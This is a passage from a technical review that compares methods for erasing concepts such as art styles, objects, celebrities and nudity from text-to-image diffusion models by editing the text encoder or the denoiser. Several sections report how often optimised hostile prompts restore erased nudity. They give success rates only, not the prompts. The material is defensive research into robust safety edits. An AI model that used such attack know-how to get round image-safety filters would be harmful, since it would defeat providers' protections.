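In the table, "removed" is the percentage of images for the target concept that the classifier no longer assigns to it. "Kept" is the percentage of images for other styles or objects that the classifier still recognises. ESD is the fine-tuning method introduced earlier as Concept Erasure, and SalUn fine-tunes the denoiser weights that matter most for the concept.

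| Method | What it edits | Style removed | Other styles kept | Object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffQuickFix | Encoder | 96.4 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 98.4 |
| HiRM-R | Encoder | 95.5 | 89.3 | 93.2 | 98.2 |
| HiRM-S | Encoder | 96.2 | 92.7 | 96.2 | 97.8 |
| UCE | Denoiser | 98.4 | 60.2 | 94.3 | 39.4 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 98.6 | 81.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 |
| MACE | Denoiser | 54.7 | 89.9 | 67.7 | 98.5 |
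| SalUn | Denoiser | 86.3 | 90.4 | 86.9 | 96.4 |

Training brought almost no advantage over DiffQuickFix here. The benchmark also checks whether objects survive the removal of a style, and whether styles survive the removal of an object. Averaging this score with the other two puts DiffQuickFix slightly ahead of HiRM-S on styles, at 95.8 to 95.5, and HiRM-S ahead on objects, at 96.9 to 96.2. Lee and colleagues point to example images in which DiffQuickFix subtly changed unrelated content, but the scores don't show a general problem.

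All three encoder edits did better overall than the denoiser edits in the table. Lee and colleagues ran MACE and DiffQuickFix themselves but took the results for UCE, ESD and SalUn from the benchmark, so they did not tune every method the same way. The "removed" score is also easy to do well on, because an unrecognisable image counts as a success.

### Nudity and hostile prompts

Training has a much clearer advantage for removing nudity. Lee and colleagues tested each edited model on all 4,703 I2P prompts and on 142 prompts that an attack had optimised against that model to bring the nudity back. The CLIP scores are for everyday captions.

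| Method | Nudity on I2P | Nudity on optimised prompts | CLIP score on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.80% | 78.17% | 0.315 |
| DiffQuickFix | 2.02% | 53.52% | 0.289 |
| HiRM-R | 0.96% | 22.54% | 0.304 |
| HiRM-S | 0.66% | 19.01% | 0.306 |
| UCE | 0.89% | 35.21% | 0.306 |
| SalUn | 0.57% | 9.80% | 0.293 |

HiRM-S left less nudity than DiffQuickFix and did less damage to ordinary images. Its advantage over denoiser edits is less clear. SalUn resisted the optimised prompts better than HiRM-S, but its images matched ordinary captions less well. UCE nearly equalled HiRM-S on everything except the optimised prompts.

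An automatic detector counted the nudity, and such detectors make mistakes, so Lee and colleagues also had a vision-language model rate the safety of images from another set of hostile prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. HiRM-R averaged 4.88, the highest of all the methods rated, and DiffQuickFix averaged 4.54. The ratings measure only safety, so a meaningless but harmless picture could score 5.

For ten objects and three styles, Lee and colleagues also tested whether the removed concept would appear when the edited model finished an image that the unedited model had begun. With HiRM-S, a classifier recognised the concept in only 9.4% of the finished images, compared with 42.7% for UCE, even though HiRM-S leaves the denoiser unchanged and the concept may already be visible when it takes over. Some denoiser methods scored lower, including STEREO, which trains against hostile prompts and reached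 3.2%. But recognition of unrelated concepts was only 52.8% with STEREO, compared with 81.1% with HiRM-S.

### Adding a denoiser edit, and moving to Flux

Since HiRM doesn't change the denoiser, a provider can combine it with a denoiser edit. Lee and colleagues tried this on Flux.1-dev, a newer model that encodes the prompt with both a CLIP text encoder and T5, a separate language model. They trained HiRM-R on Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder and put the edited encoder into Flux without further training.

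The table gives the percentage of images in which nudity was detected, for one set of adversarial prompts and for I2P. EraseAnything was designed for Flux and modifies the denoiser.

| Edit to Flux | Hostile prompts, alone | Hostile prompts, with HiRM-R | I2P, alone | I2P, with HiRM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.42 | 37.89 | 4.49 | 3.23 |
| ESD | 41.05 | 12.63 | 2.93 | 2.51 |
| Concept Ablation | 11.58 | 3.16 | 1.83 | 1.11 |
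| EraseAnything | 29.47 | 3.16 | 2.64 | 1.57 |

Adding HiRM-R helped in every row of the table and changed the CLIP score on everyday captions by at most 0.001. But on a different set of hostile prompts, not included in the table, adding HiRM-R to Concept Ablation raised detected nudity from 3.20% to 4.40%.

HiRM-R transfers to Flux less well than its results on hostile prompts suggest. Lee and colleagues say that it reduces nudity by nearly half, but the reduction on I2P is only 28%. T5 still passes on the unedited prompt, which may explain the difference. DiffQuickFix transferred worse, with 57.89% on the hostile prompts and 4.44% on I2P.

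Combining edits can also increase their side effects. In Stable Diffusion, Lee and colleagues combined HiRM-S, used to remove nudity, with SPEED, a denoiser edit that removed 50 celebrities. The combined model still removed those celebrities, but accuracy for the celebrities it should have kept fell from 88.48% with SPEED alone to 79.30%.

### Clipout's masked copies

HiRM-S needs a replacement and HiRM-R needs random directions, while Clipout uses only the concept's own embedding, the vector that the encoder produces for it. Liu and Mu, in *Removing Concepts from Text-to-Image Models with Only Negative Samples*, presented the method at NeurIPS in 2025. Clipout makes many copies of the embedding, sets a random part of each copy to zero, and trains the encoder to make the copies unlike each other. With $z$ for the embedding and $m_i$ for a random mask of zeros and ones, the loss is

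$$\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,\text{sim}(z\odot m_i,\;z\odot m_j)/\tau}-\frac1\tau$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $N$ is the number of copies, and $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Ordinary contrastive training treats masked copies of one vector as matching examples and pulls them together, but Clipout reverses this to ruin the representation.

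Two masked copies of an embedding can't have a negative cosine similarity, because any entry that both keep has the same value in each, so their inner product is a sum of squares. This contradicts Liu and Mu, who use cosine similarity in their analysis and write that the copies tend towards opposite directions. The encoder can still make the copies less alike by concentrating the embedding in a few entries. If each mask keeps half of the entries, two copies of an evenly spread vector have a similarity of about 0.5. If a single entry dominates the vector, the average similarity falls to about 0.375, because often only one of the two copies keeps that entry. Such an embedding may be too unusual for the denoiser to interpret.

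The loss doesn't include any other prompt. Liu and Mu offer a proof that other concepts should be largely unaffected, but it assumes that the embedding's entries are statistically independent. CLIP's training doesn't ensure this, so the effect on other concepts has to be tested.

Liu and Mu tested Clipout on photographs of people from VGGFace2. They first taught the model a specific person under the name "sks person", using three personalisation methods (Textual Inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA). They then removed that person and checked how the model responded to prompts for a man or woman in general. The identity match compares the generated face with the real person's.

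| Personalisation method | No face found, target | Identity match, target | No face found, other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 2% → 80% | 0.60 → 0.13 | 8% → 11% |
| DreamBooth | 6% → 94% | 0.66 → 0.33 | 0% → 3% |
| LoRA | 2% → 95% | 0.63 → 0.10 | 2% → 14% |

Clipout hides the person mostly by removing the face. That protects their privacy, but a user who asks for a portrait will usually get a picture without a recognisable face. ESD left a detectable face in 67% to 89% of the target's images. After DreamBooth, ESD's identity match was 0.24, lower than Clipout's, so ESD may be preferable if the picture should still show somebody. Clipout had little effect on images of other people, except after LoRA.

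Liu and Mu tested Clipout on faces against ESD and other methods that don't edit the text encoder, but not against a closed-form encoder edit. The obvious one to compare would be DiffQuickFix, which could map "sks person" to "person" in about a second.

### Unlearning from four photographs

Two methods from 2024 had already trained the encoder to remove concepts, using a loss computed from the denoiser's output. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, used four photographs of the concept. Normal training teaches a model to predict the noise added to a photograph, given its caption. Fuchi and Takagi reversed this objective, training the encoder to produce caption vectors that made the prediction worse. Because the error can always grow, they stopped after four or five passes. They changed all the encoder's feed-forward layers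 and its last self-attention layer.

The method takes 7 to 8 seconds per concept and needs no replacement text. After the edit, prompts for Snoopy produced a dog, and prompts for the Eiffel Tower produced a generic tower. The edit also affected related concepts. When Fuchi and Takagi removed Monet's style, the CLIP score against "Monet" fell from 0.276 to 0.179, and the score for Van Gogh's style fell more than half as much, from 0.264 to 0.207. A provider that removes one artist's style on request is unlikely to want to weaken another's.

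### AdvUnlearn and portable encoders

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, trained the encoder against hostile prompts. Their method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between finding a short addition to the prompt that brings the removed concept back and updating the encoder's weights so that the concept disappears even with that addition. The updates use ESD's objective, which pushes the denoiser's noise prediction away from the concept.

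AdvUnlearn includes a term to protect other concepts. It penalises changes in the noise prediction for prompts drawn from a set of 243, such as "a photo of" followed by an everyday object. A language model had first removed prompts related to the target. The results for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 show why this protection matters:

| Method | Trained part | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
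| Unedited | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Training the encoder with ESD's objective alone nearly eliminated nudity but ruined image quality. AdvUnlearn gave up some robustness to keep FID close to the original model's. With the same objective and protection for image quality, training the encoder worked much better than training the denoiser.

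For Van Gogh's style, AdvUnlearn reduced attack success to 2%, compared with 36% for the best denoiser edit tested, and hardly changed general image quality. Training only the encoder's first layer was enough for styles and objects, but nudity required training more layers. DiffQuickFix likewise succeeded on styles and objects but had trouble with nudity.

A trained encoder can also be used in another model that has the same kind of encoder. Zhang and colleagues moved theirs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 1.5 and to two customised models, DreamShaper and Protogen.

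| Model | Attack success, own encoder | Attack success, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 → 19.27 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 → 27.40 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 → 24.47 |

Transferring the encoder to version 1.5 caused no loss, but most attacks still succeeded in DreamShaper. AdvUnlearn evaluates its encoder with version 1.4's denoiser, so the result may depend on how closely the new denoiser resembles that one. HiRM and DiffQuickFix don't use the denoiser to compute the edit. Lee and colleagues transferred encoders edited with each method to denoisers that others had customised with LoRA, and both encoders still removed the concept in the example images.

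### Costs and missing comparisons

The closed-form methods are not always faster. The times below come from the methods' papers and from Lee and colleagues' conference slides, and were measured on different hardware.

| Method | How it gets the weights | Time per concept | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffQuickFix | Formula | About 1 second | Concept and replacement |
| ReFACT | Search, then formula | Up to 2 minutes | Concept, target and source |
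| EMCID | Search, then joint formula | Up to 92 seconds for the search | Concept and destination, or photographs |
| HiRM | Training | 1.6 seconds | Concept, and a replacement for HiRM-S |
| Few-shot unlearning | Training | 7 to 8 seconds | Four photographs and captions |
| AdvUnlearn | Training | About 22 hours | Concept and prompts to preserve |

HiRM is fast because it trains on one short prompt and never runs the denoiser. It needs 1.6 GB of graphics memory, the same as DiffQuickFix. AdvUnlearn is slow because each of its 1,000 updates includes 30 attack steps. With one attack step per update, it would take about 3.4 hours, but the attack success rate on nudity rises from 21.13% to 28.87%.

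AdvUnlearn's long training may not be worth it for removing nudity. Under the same type of attack, about as many prompts succeeded against HiRM-S (19.01%) as against AdvUnlearn (21.13%), and HiRM-S lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions less (by 0.009 compared with 0.021). These figures come from different groups, and nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly.

Lee and colleagues compared HiRM with only one closed-form encoder edit, DiffQuickFix. They did not test ReFACT or EMCID, and neither did Zhang and colleagues or Fuchi and Takagi. ReFACT and EMCID would be stronger baselines than DiffQuickFix because both check their values against the encoder's final output and protect common keys.

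The evidence favours closed-form methods for editing a long list of concepts. Lee and colleagues trained separate HiRM edits for six styles and averaged the changes. This removed the six styles 88.33% of the time, but only 65.56% of images for other styles remained recognisable, compared with about 90% after a single removal. They attribute this loss to the simple averaging, and training on all six styles together might do better. EMCID's joint formula edited hundreds of concepts with less apparent damage, although it was tested on a different benchmark.

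The trained methods are also of little use for updating facts. Clipout, few-shot unlearning and AdvUnlearn don't let the user choose a replacement. HiRM-S does, and could in principle map "The President of the United States" to "Joe Biden", but Lee and colleagues report only removals.

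## Does editing the encoder disturb other prompts less than editing the denoiser?

Arad and colleagues found that ReFACT, which edits the encoder, left other prompts intact more often than TIME, the first closed-form edit to the denoiser. It is less clear whether editing the encoder caused the difference, because the two methods also differ in many other ways. Newer denoiser edits also protect other concepts in ways that TIME does not.

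### Two closed-form edits to the denoiser

TIME applies DiffQuickFix's least-squares formula to $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the cross-attention layers, so the keys in the formula are the text encoder's output vectors. Only the penalty $\lambda$ on changes to each matrix limits the effect on other prompts. Orgad and colleagues designed TIME to edit implicit assumptions, the details that a prompt leaves open and the model fills in, such as the colour of roses.

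UCE, introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), edits the same matrices but adds a list of concepts to keep. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) describes it as a combination of TIME and MEMIT, the language-model method behind EMCID. For each matrix, UCE minimises

$$\sum_i\|Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\|^2+\sum_j\|Wp_j-W_0p_j\|^2$$

where $c_i$ is the text vector of a concept to remove, $c_i^*$ is the vector of its replacement, and $p_j$ is the vector of a concept to keep. The first sum redirects the unwanted concepts, and the second asks the new matrix to return its old output for everything on the list. A third term, according to *Empty SPACE* (2026), gives some further protection and guarantees that the matrix in the solution has an inverse.

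Upman et al. (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, note that closed-form weight edits of this kind depend on an explicit list or penalty to protect other concepts. Only the general penalty protects an unlisted concept.

### ReFACT against TIME

Arad and colleagues made each edit in a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, used 25 seeds per prompt, and evaluated the images with a large CLIP model from LAION. Orgad and Belinkov worked on both TIME and ReFACT, so TIME's scores are probably not due to unfamiliarity with the method.

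| Test set | Model | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME dataset | Unedited | 4.3% | 6.2% | 95.7% | 12.67 |
| TIME dataset | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% | 12.10 |
| TIME dataset | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% | 12.48 |
| RoAD | Unedited | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% | 12.67 |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% | 17.56 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% | 12.47 |

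Specificity should be measured as the drop from the unedited model's score. On RoAD, ReFACT lost 4 points and TIME lost 24. On the TIME dataset, ReFACT lost 16.5 points and TIME lost 19.7, so most of ReFACT's advantage disappears on the kind of edit TIME was made for.

The remaining gap of three points is small compared with the effect of choosing which layer to edit. On the TIME dataset's validation set, ReFACT's specificity ranged from 80.3% when Arad and colleagues edited layer 8 to 89.2% when they edited layer 5. Generality moved the other way, from 80.7% at layer 8 to 70.8% at layer 5. This is the usual trade-off, since an edit that affects more related prompts tends to affect more unrelated ones too. ReFACT's better result on the TIME dataset is therefore its gain of 24 points in generality over TIME without losing specificity.

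ReFACT's specificity may be lower on the TIME dataset (79%) than on RoAD (95%) because TIME's test is harder to pass. TIME edits add a detail to an object, so a slight change of colour in a neighbouring object can count as a failure. On RoAD, an image of Prince Harry fails only if it looks more like Prince William than Harry. The TIME score may therefore be a better guide to small side effects.

In one example, editing "ice cream" to "strawberry ice cream" with TIME also changed the colour of plain ice, but the same edit with ReFACT did not. This is probably because TIME pairs every word the two prompts share, including "ice". Attention in CLIP is causal, so the vector at "ice" in the original prompt is the same whether or not "cream" follows. In the new prompt, "ice" comes after "strawberry", so its vector also encodes the flavour. TIME therefore makes the denoiser treat "ice" as strawberry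 ice in any prompt that begins the same way as the original. ReFACT edits only at "cream", where the key already depends on both words.

This advantage comes from the choice of token, and a denoiser edit can use the same token. For example, UCE's published code uses only the last token of the concept's name.

### How fair was the comparison?

Arad and colleagues had to adapt TIME because it was not built for RoAD's edits. For roles, they wrote the new fact into the old prompt, as in "Joe Biden as the President of the United States". Appearances were harder because TIME pairs words that both prompts share, and "apple" and "avocado" have none in common. For these entries, which make up more than half of RoAD, TIME edited only the padding vectors.

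That adaptation alone could explain much of the damage. Almost every prompt has padding, and the padding vectors of different prompts may be more alike than their word vectors. An edit that acts on padding vectors would then affect a wide range of prompts. This explanation would also fit the higher FID and the incoherent images that some edits caused, such as the edit from cauliflower to leek.

Arad and colleagues tried to find out whether TIME's design or the location of its edits was at fault. They made two variants of TIME that edit only the end-of-sequence vector. One of them also aimed directly at the target prompt, such as "Joe Biden", as ReFACT does. The table shows the results on RoAD's ten validation edits.

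| Method | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, as in the main test | 42% | 79% |
| TIME, end-of-sequence vector only | 17% | 96% |
| TIME, end-of-sequence vector only, aimed at the target | 31% | 94% |
| ReFACT, layer 7 | 97% | 94% |

The poor overall results of every variant don't establish that the difference lies in the component being edited, as Arad and colleagues conclude. The variants still lacked ReFACT's search for a value and its matrix $C$, which protects common keys. They also didn't edit the padding vectors, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 dozens of these carry nearly the same information as the end-of-sequence vector. The denoiser could still get the old concept from the padding, which would explain the low generality.

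The variants show that a denoiser edit can match ReFACT's specificity, but this is easy for an edit that achieves little, since the unedited model has the highest specificity.

The lenient scoring that Gu and colleagues criticised also affects specificity, because an unrelated image passes if CLIP scores it as closer to the old label than to the new one. For example, a distorted image of Prince Harry passes as long as it doesn't look like Prince William. An edit can also change a prompt's images without making them more like the target. After the edit from Trump to Biden, the prompts "A president" and "The president" mostly gave the same kind of image as before, but a few seeds that had produced Trump now produced a generic president who resembled neither man. ReFACT's FID stayed at the unedited model's level on both test sets, which is evidence against general damage but doesn't rule out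 harm to a few closely related concepts.

### Where TIME does better: faces

TIME is better than ReFACT at changing one feature of a person. When Arad and colleagues added glasses to a celebrity, TIME kept the face the same, while ReFACT added the glasses but changed the whole face, sometimes enough to make it a different person.

The specificity score doesn't measure this failure, because it covers only prompts that should not change, and the damage is in images for the edited prompt. The efficacy score may even count such an image as a success, because it only requires the image to have a higher CLIP score with the name plus glasses than with the name alone.

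Causal attention offers a plausible explanation. Suppose the edit changes a name to the same name followed by "wearing glasses". The vector at the name is identical in both prompts because the added words come later. For that token, TIME therefore fits $W_K$ and $W_V$ to their original outputs, which protects the person's identity. The edit adds the glasses through the end-of-sequence and padding vectors. ReFACT instead replaces a layer's output at the name itself, and its objective has no term for preserving the rest of the face.

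This weakness hardly matters to a provider who wants the model to depict a new office holder, because the edit is meant to replace the old face. For changing a default detail of a person, TIME does better in Arad and colleagues' examples.

### DiffQuickFix and its nine neighbours

Basu and colleagues checked for side effects using the ten concepts from their removal tests. They removed one concept at a time, generated images for the other nine, and measured the CLIP score between each image and its caption. The scores stayed essentially the same as the unedited model's, whichever concept they removed. In their example images, a model that could no longer imitate Van Gogh could still imitate Monet.

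The result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because most of the nine concepts are very different from the one removed. There is little reason to expect that removing Nemo would affect Salvador Dalí, for example, and none of the other concepts is a fish. The closest pair, cats in general and Grumpy Cat, is an awkward test case. If an edit that removes cats leaves Grumpy Cat unchanged, the measure counts that as good preservation, but a provider might consider the removal incomplete because Grumpy Cat is a cat.

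The score also covers the whole caption. For "A painting of mountains, in the style of Monet", an image that still shows mountains but in a weaker Monet style could score nearly as well as before. A test with painters closer to Van Gogh and a classifier for style alone would be much more likely to detect damage.

Basu and colleagues compared DiffQuickFix only with the unedited model here, although they had two fine-tuned denoisers from their other tests. They did not measure Concept Ablation's effect on the same nine concepts, but they note that its developers reported harm to surrounding concepts in some cases. Lee and colleagues' tests on UnlearnCanvas provide better evidence. In those tests, DiffQuickFix kept far more of the other styles and objects than UCE did, but no more of the other objects than MACE did.

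### How much context each edit receives

The location of an edit determines what its keys can distinguish. ReFACT edits a middle layer of the encoder, where several rounds of attention have added information from the earlier words to the vector at the last subject token. It can therefore change "ice cream" and leave "ice" alone. DiffQuickFix edits the first attention layer, where there has been only one round. It has less information for distinguishing the "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" from the country, though one round may be enough.

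More context could also make it harder to change one concept without changing another. For example, the keys for Van Gogh and Monet may become more alike as the encoder represents both as painters. ReFACT's layer comparison shows no clear benefit or harm from added context. Specificity was higher in the last layer tested than in the first on RoAD's validation set (96.2% vs. 93.5%), but lower on the TIME dataset's (83.2% vs. 88.4%).

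The denoiser receives vectors from the end of this process, so an edit there applies to vectors that already include all the context the encoder can provide. Because a concept's vector varies with the rest of the prompt, it is hard to predict which vector will represent the concept. For example, a user who asks UCE to keep "church" supplies one vector, but the prompt "An image of church" produces a somewhat different one.

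One disadvantage of editing the encoder is that any unwanted change to the text vectors reaches every cross-attention layer. A denoiser edit can leave some layers untouched, as LocoEdit does, but this may not prevent changes to other prompts' images, because the unwanted change might be in the layers that matter most.

### When exact protection is not exact

The effect of context is easiest to see in a method that should not disturb listed concepts at all. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, CVPR 2026; a different group from the one that developed AdvUnlearn) presents such a method, a denoiser edit called DP. DP makes keeping the listed concepts a strict condition rather than a goal, as it is in UCE.

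The first projection chooses the replacement. Instead of taking a single word such as "temple" for "church", the user can supply several safe concepts, and DP finds the combination of their vectors that is closest to the vector being removed. This step is optional. The second projection restricts the edit to directions that none of the listed concepts use. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that together cover every direction at right angles to the list. For one concept $c$ with replacement $c^*$, the change to the matrix is

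$$\Delta W=\frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,(U^\top c)^\top U^\top}{\|U^\top c\|^2}$$

For a listed concept $p$, $U^\top p$ is zero, so the output does not change. For $c$, the fraction reduces to $W_0(c^*-c)$, so the new matrix maps $c$ to exactly the output the old one gave for the replacement $c^*$. Both conditions can hold together unless $c$ is a linear combination of the listed concept vectors.

UCE offers no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues show that when UCE edits a single concept $c$, a listed concept $p$ moves by this fraction of the distance that $c$ moves:

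$$\frac{|c^\top N^{-1}p|}{c^\top N^{-1}c},\qquad N=cc^\top+\sum_j p_jp_j^\top$$

Apart from the absolute value, this is the fraction from ReFACT's formula with $N$ in place of $C$. The same algebra therefore describes how encoder edits and denoiser edits disturb other prompts, but the vectors in it differ.

Zhang and colleagues compare UCE to a regression line, which minimises the total error without passing through every point. The comparison suits a long list better than a short one, because a few dozen text vectors of 768 numbers each are normally linearly independent, so one matrix can redirect the target and keep every listed output exactly. With so few vectors, $N$ has no inverse unless UCE adds its third term, which pulls the solution away from the exact one. DP in effect removes this compromise.

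Exact protection covers only the listed inputs. In the two-dimensional example from the earlier sections, protecting $(0.6,\,0.8)$ exactly makes the unlisted input $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ move 1.25 times as far as the edited input.

In practice, the edits slightly damaged even the listed concepts. Zhang and colleagues removed ten ImageNet objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and used an image classifier to check the other nine. Average accuracy on those nine fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. The researchers give two reasons for this loss. CLIP's encoder adds a position vector to each token, so the same word enters the encoder differently at different places in the prompt. Self-attention then mixes the words, so the vector at "church" carries some information from the words before it. So the condition $\Delta Wp=0$ holds for the vector on the list but not for the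 slightly different one that a real prompt produces.

Mixing probably describes both effects better. Zhang and colleagues write the vector that reaches the edited matrix as the word's own vector plus a position vector. That is accurate at the encoder's input, but the vector passes through twelve blocks before it reaches cross-attention, and by then position and meaning are no longer separate terms in a sum.

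If mixing is the problem, an edit made before any mixing should avoid it. Zhang and colleagues make this argument for editing an embedding layer, which handles each token's content before position and self-attention are applied. An edit there that preserves the listed words' vectors would preserve them in every prompt. The input vectors retrained by He and colleagues work on the same principle, but such edits can't take context into account.

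To support this, Zhang and colleagues used FLUX and applied DP and UCE to its embedding layers instead of its attention layers. The average loss for other objects was only 0.6 points with DP and 2.2 with UCE. (Their text gives UCE's loss as 23.9%, but in their table that number is how often the classifier still recognised the removed object.) Both methods did less damage than in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the change of model could also explain this.

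It is also doubtful that the edited layers come before the mixing. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follows UCE's procedure for FLUX too, and it places the embedding layers in the denoiser, where they would receive text that an encoder had already processed. The images suggest the same. With identical text vectors and the same seed, an edited model should reproduce the unedited model's image exactly, but Zhang and colleagues measured an average structural similarity of 0.88 for kept concepts with DP and 0.80 with UCE, where 1 would mean identical images. Words elsewhere in the prompt may account for some of the difference, but protection in FLUX was clearly not exact.

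### Does ReFACT's advantage hold against newer denoiser edits?

TIME does not represent today's denoiser edits well. The table shows how many percentage points recognition accuracy fell for other concepts after editing with UCE or either of two methods from 2026. OCE is Sun and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues ran the tests in the first two rows, and Sun and colleagues ran the rest, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

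| What the edit removed | Loss with UCE | Loss with the newer method |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten ImageNet objects | 6.7 | 2.4 (DP) |
| One of five painters' styles | 1.1 | 0.5 (DP) |
| One of five everyday objects and animals | 0.2 | 0.0 (OCE) |
| 10 celebrities | 6.6 | 0.6 (OCE) |
| 100 celebrities | 20.7 | 3.1 (OCE) |

The newer methods also removed their targets more thoroughly than UCE. DP left the target object recognisable in 0.8% of images, compared with 7.8% for UCE. When 100 celebrities were removed, a detector still recognised them in 3.4% of images after OCE and in 58.7% after UCE.

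OCE multiplies the old matrix $W$ by a rotation $P$, which turns the outputs without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Sun and colleagues choose the rotation that moves the unwanted concepts away from their old meaning while keeping other outputs as close as possible to where they were. They compute it directly with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix. They argue that ordinary edits, which add a correction to the matrix, harm other concepts because the correction changes lengths and angles as well as the direction that carries the meaning.

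OCE also uses a form of protection that ReFACT and EMCID already had. Sun and colleagues summarise the text vectors of 30,000 everyday captions in one matrix, which plays the same role as $C$. When they removed 100 celebrities, leaving out the captions worsened FID from 18.33 to 22.76 but barely changed accuracy for other celebrities, which went from 94.4% to 94.3%. The matrix thus protected ordinary images but had almost no effect on the concepts closest to those removed. If the same is true in the encoder, the Wikipedia text behind ReFACT's $C$ may explain its good FID without giving much protection to close neighbours such as Prince Harry.

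These losses can't be set beside ReFACT's. UCE alone lost anywhere from 0.2 to 20.7 points across the five rows, so the choice of test can matter more than the choice of method. Even within one row, the average hides large differences. UCE cost other objects 20.8 points when Zhang and colleagues removed cassette players and nothing when they removed English springers. Part of the cassette player's problem was again the choice of token. UCE edited only "player", and when Zhang and colleagues had it edit the whole phrase, the loss fell to 16.2 points. (Their text attributes this change to the golf ball, but the starting values are those of the cassette player.)

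The tests also differ in whether the edit was given a list of concepts to preserve. Zhang and colleagues scored concepts that were on their list. ReFACT received no list, so RoAD's negative prompts tested its effect on concepts that nobody had singled out. A provider needs both kinds of result, because it can list the concepts obviously related to a painter but not everything its users will ask for. Zhang and colleagues defend short lists by citing earlier findings that removing a concept mostly affects a small set of related ones. If so, a good list is feasible, but a test on unrelated objects such as chain saws and French horns will miss most of the harm.

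ReFACT's advantage over TIME is well supported for replacing one thing with another, but there is no good reason to assume that it would still be ahead against DP or OCE. The advantage probably owes more to ReFACT's use of the last subject token, its search for the value and its protection of common keys than to editing the encoder. Arad and colleagues tested no closed-form denoiser edit other than TIME, and Zhang and colleagues did not test an encoder edit. Sun and colleagues included AdvUnlearn, but it trains the encoder instead of using a formula, and they compared it with OCE only on removing nudity. Xiong and colleagues ran ReFACT alongside UCE, but ReFACT's edits had become unreliable by 30 concepts.

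A fair test would hold those choices fixed and change only the location of the edit. One could apply DP's strict condition to the matrix that DiffQuickFix edits, give UCE and DP the same list and replacement, and adjust all the edits until they remove the target equally often. The key comparison would then be how much each edit disturbs close neighbours that were not on the list, such as other Post-Impressionists when Van Gogh is removed.

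## Do the methods work on models with other or several text encoders?

ReFACT, DiffQuickFix and EMCID were designed for models with a single CLIP text encoder. Many later models combine several encoders or use a language model instead of CLIP.

| Model | Text encoders | Attention in the encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 | One CLIP encoder | Causal |
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | Causal |
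| DeepFloyd | T5 | Two-way |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | Causal in CLIP, two-way in T5 |
| FLUX.1 | One CLIP encoder and T5 | Causal in CLIP, two-way in T5 |
| SANA | Gemma, a language model | Causal |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model | Causal |
| FLUX.2-dev | A Mistral vision-language model | Causal |

A larger CLIP encoder seems to cause few problems. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has one, causal tracing identified the same layer as in earlier versions, the first self-attention layer. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, which Basu, Rezaei and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, describes that layer as suitable for fast edits in version 2.1 too. However, Basu and colleagues' published removal scores for DiffQuickFix come from version 1.4.

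### Tracing on SDXL and DeepFloyd

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues repeated the tracing on SDXL, a 2023 model with two CLIP encoders, and on DeepFloyd, which uses T5, which Google trained on text alone. They found no single text-encoder state that restored the image in either model. They conclude that such a state arises only when a model's sole text encoder is a CLIP encoder.

This is a broad conclusion from a handful of models, and the result for SDXL may have a simpler cause. If tracing restores a layer in only one encoder, the other encoder still passes on the corrupted name, so the first layer of each CLIP encoder could fail the test even if it matters as much as it does in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Restoring the first layer in both encoders at once would test this explanation.

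The experiments on GPT-J showed that tracing is also a poor guide to which layer to edit. An encoder edit might therefore still work in SDXL despite the missing causal state, but Basu and colleagues' reason for choosing the first layer doesn't apply there.

### What a second encoder does to an edit

SDXL joins the two encoders' vectors for each token end to end, giving one vector of 2,048 numbers. If $c^{(1)}$ and $c^{(2)}$ are the two parts, a cross-attention layer computes

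$$W_K\,c = W_K^{(1)}c^{(1)} + W_K^{(2)}c^{(2)}$$

where $W_K^{(1)}$ and $W_K^{(2)}$ are the blocks of columns that multiply each part. The same holds for $W_V$. An edit to the first encoder changes only the first term, so the second encoder still delivers "Van Gogh" to every cross-attention layer. How much of the style remains in the image depends on how heavily the denoiser relies on each part.

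Changing a fact could also leave the encoders inconsistent with each other. If one encoder represents "The President of the United States" as Joe Biden and the other still represents the phrase as Donald Trump, the denoiser receives conflicting inputs and might draw a mixture of the two men.

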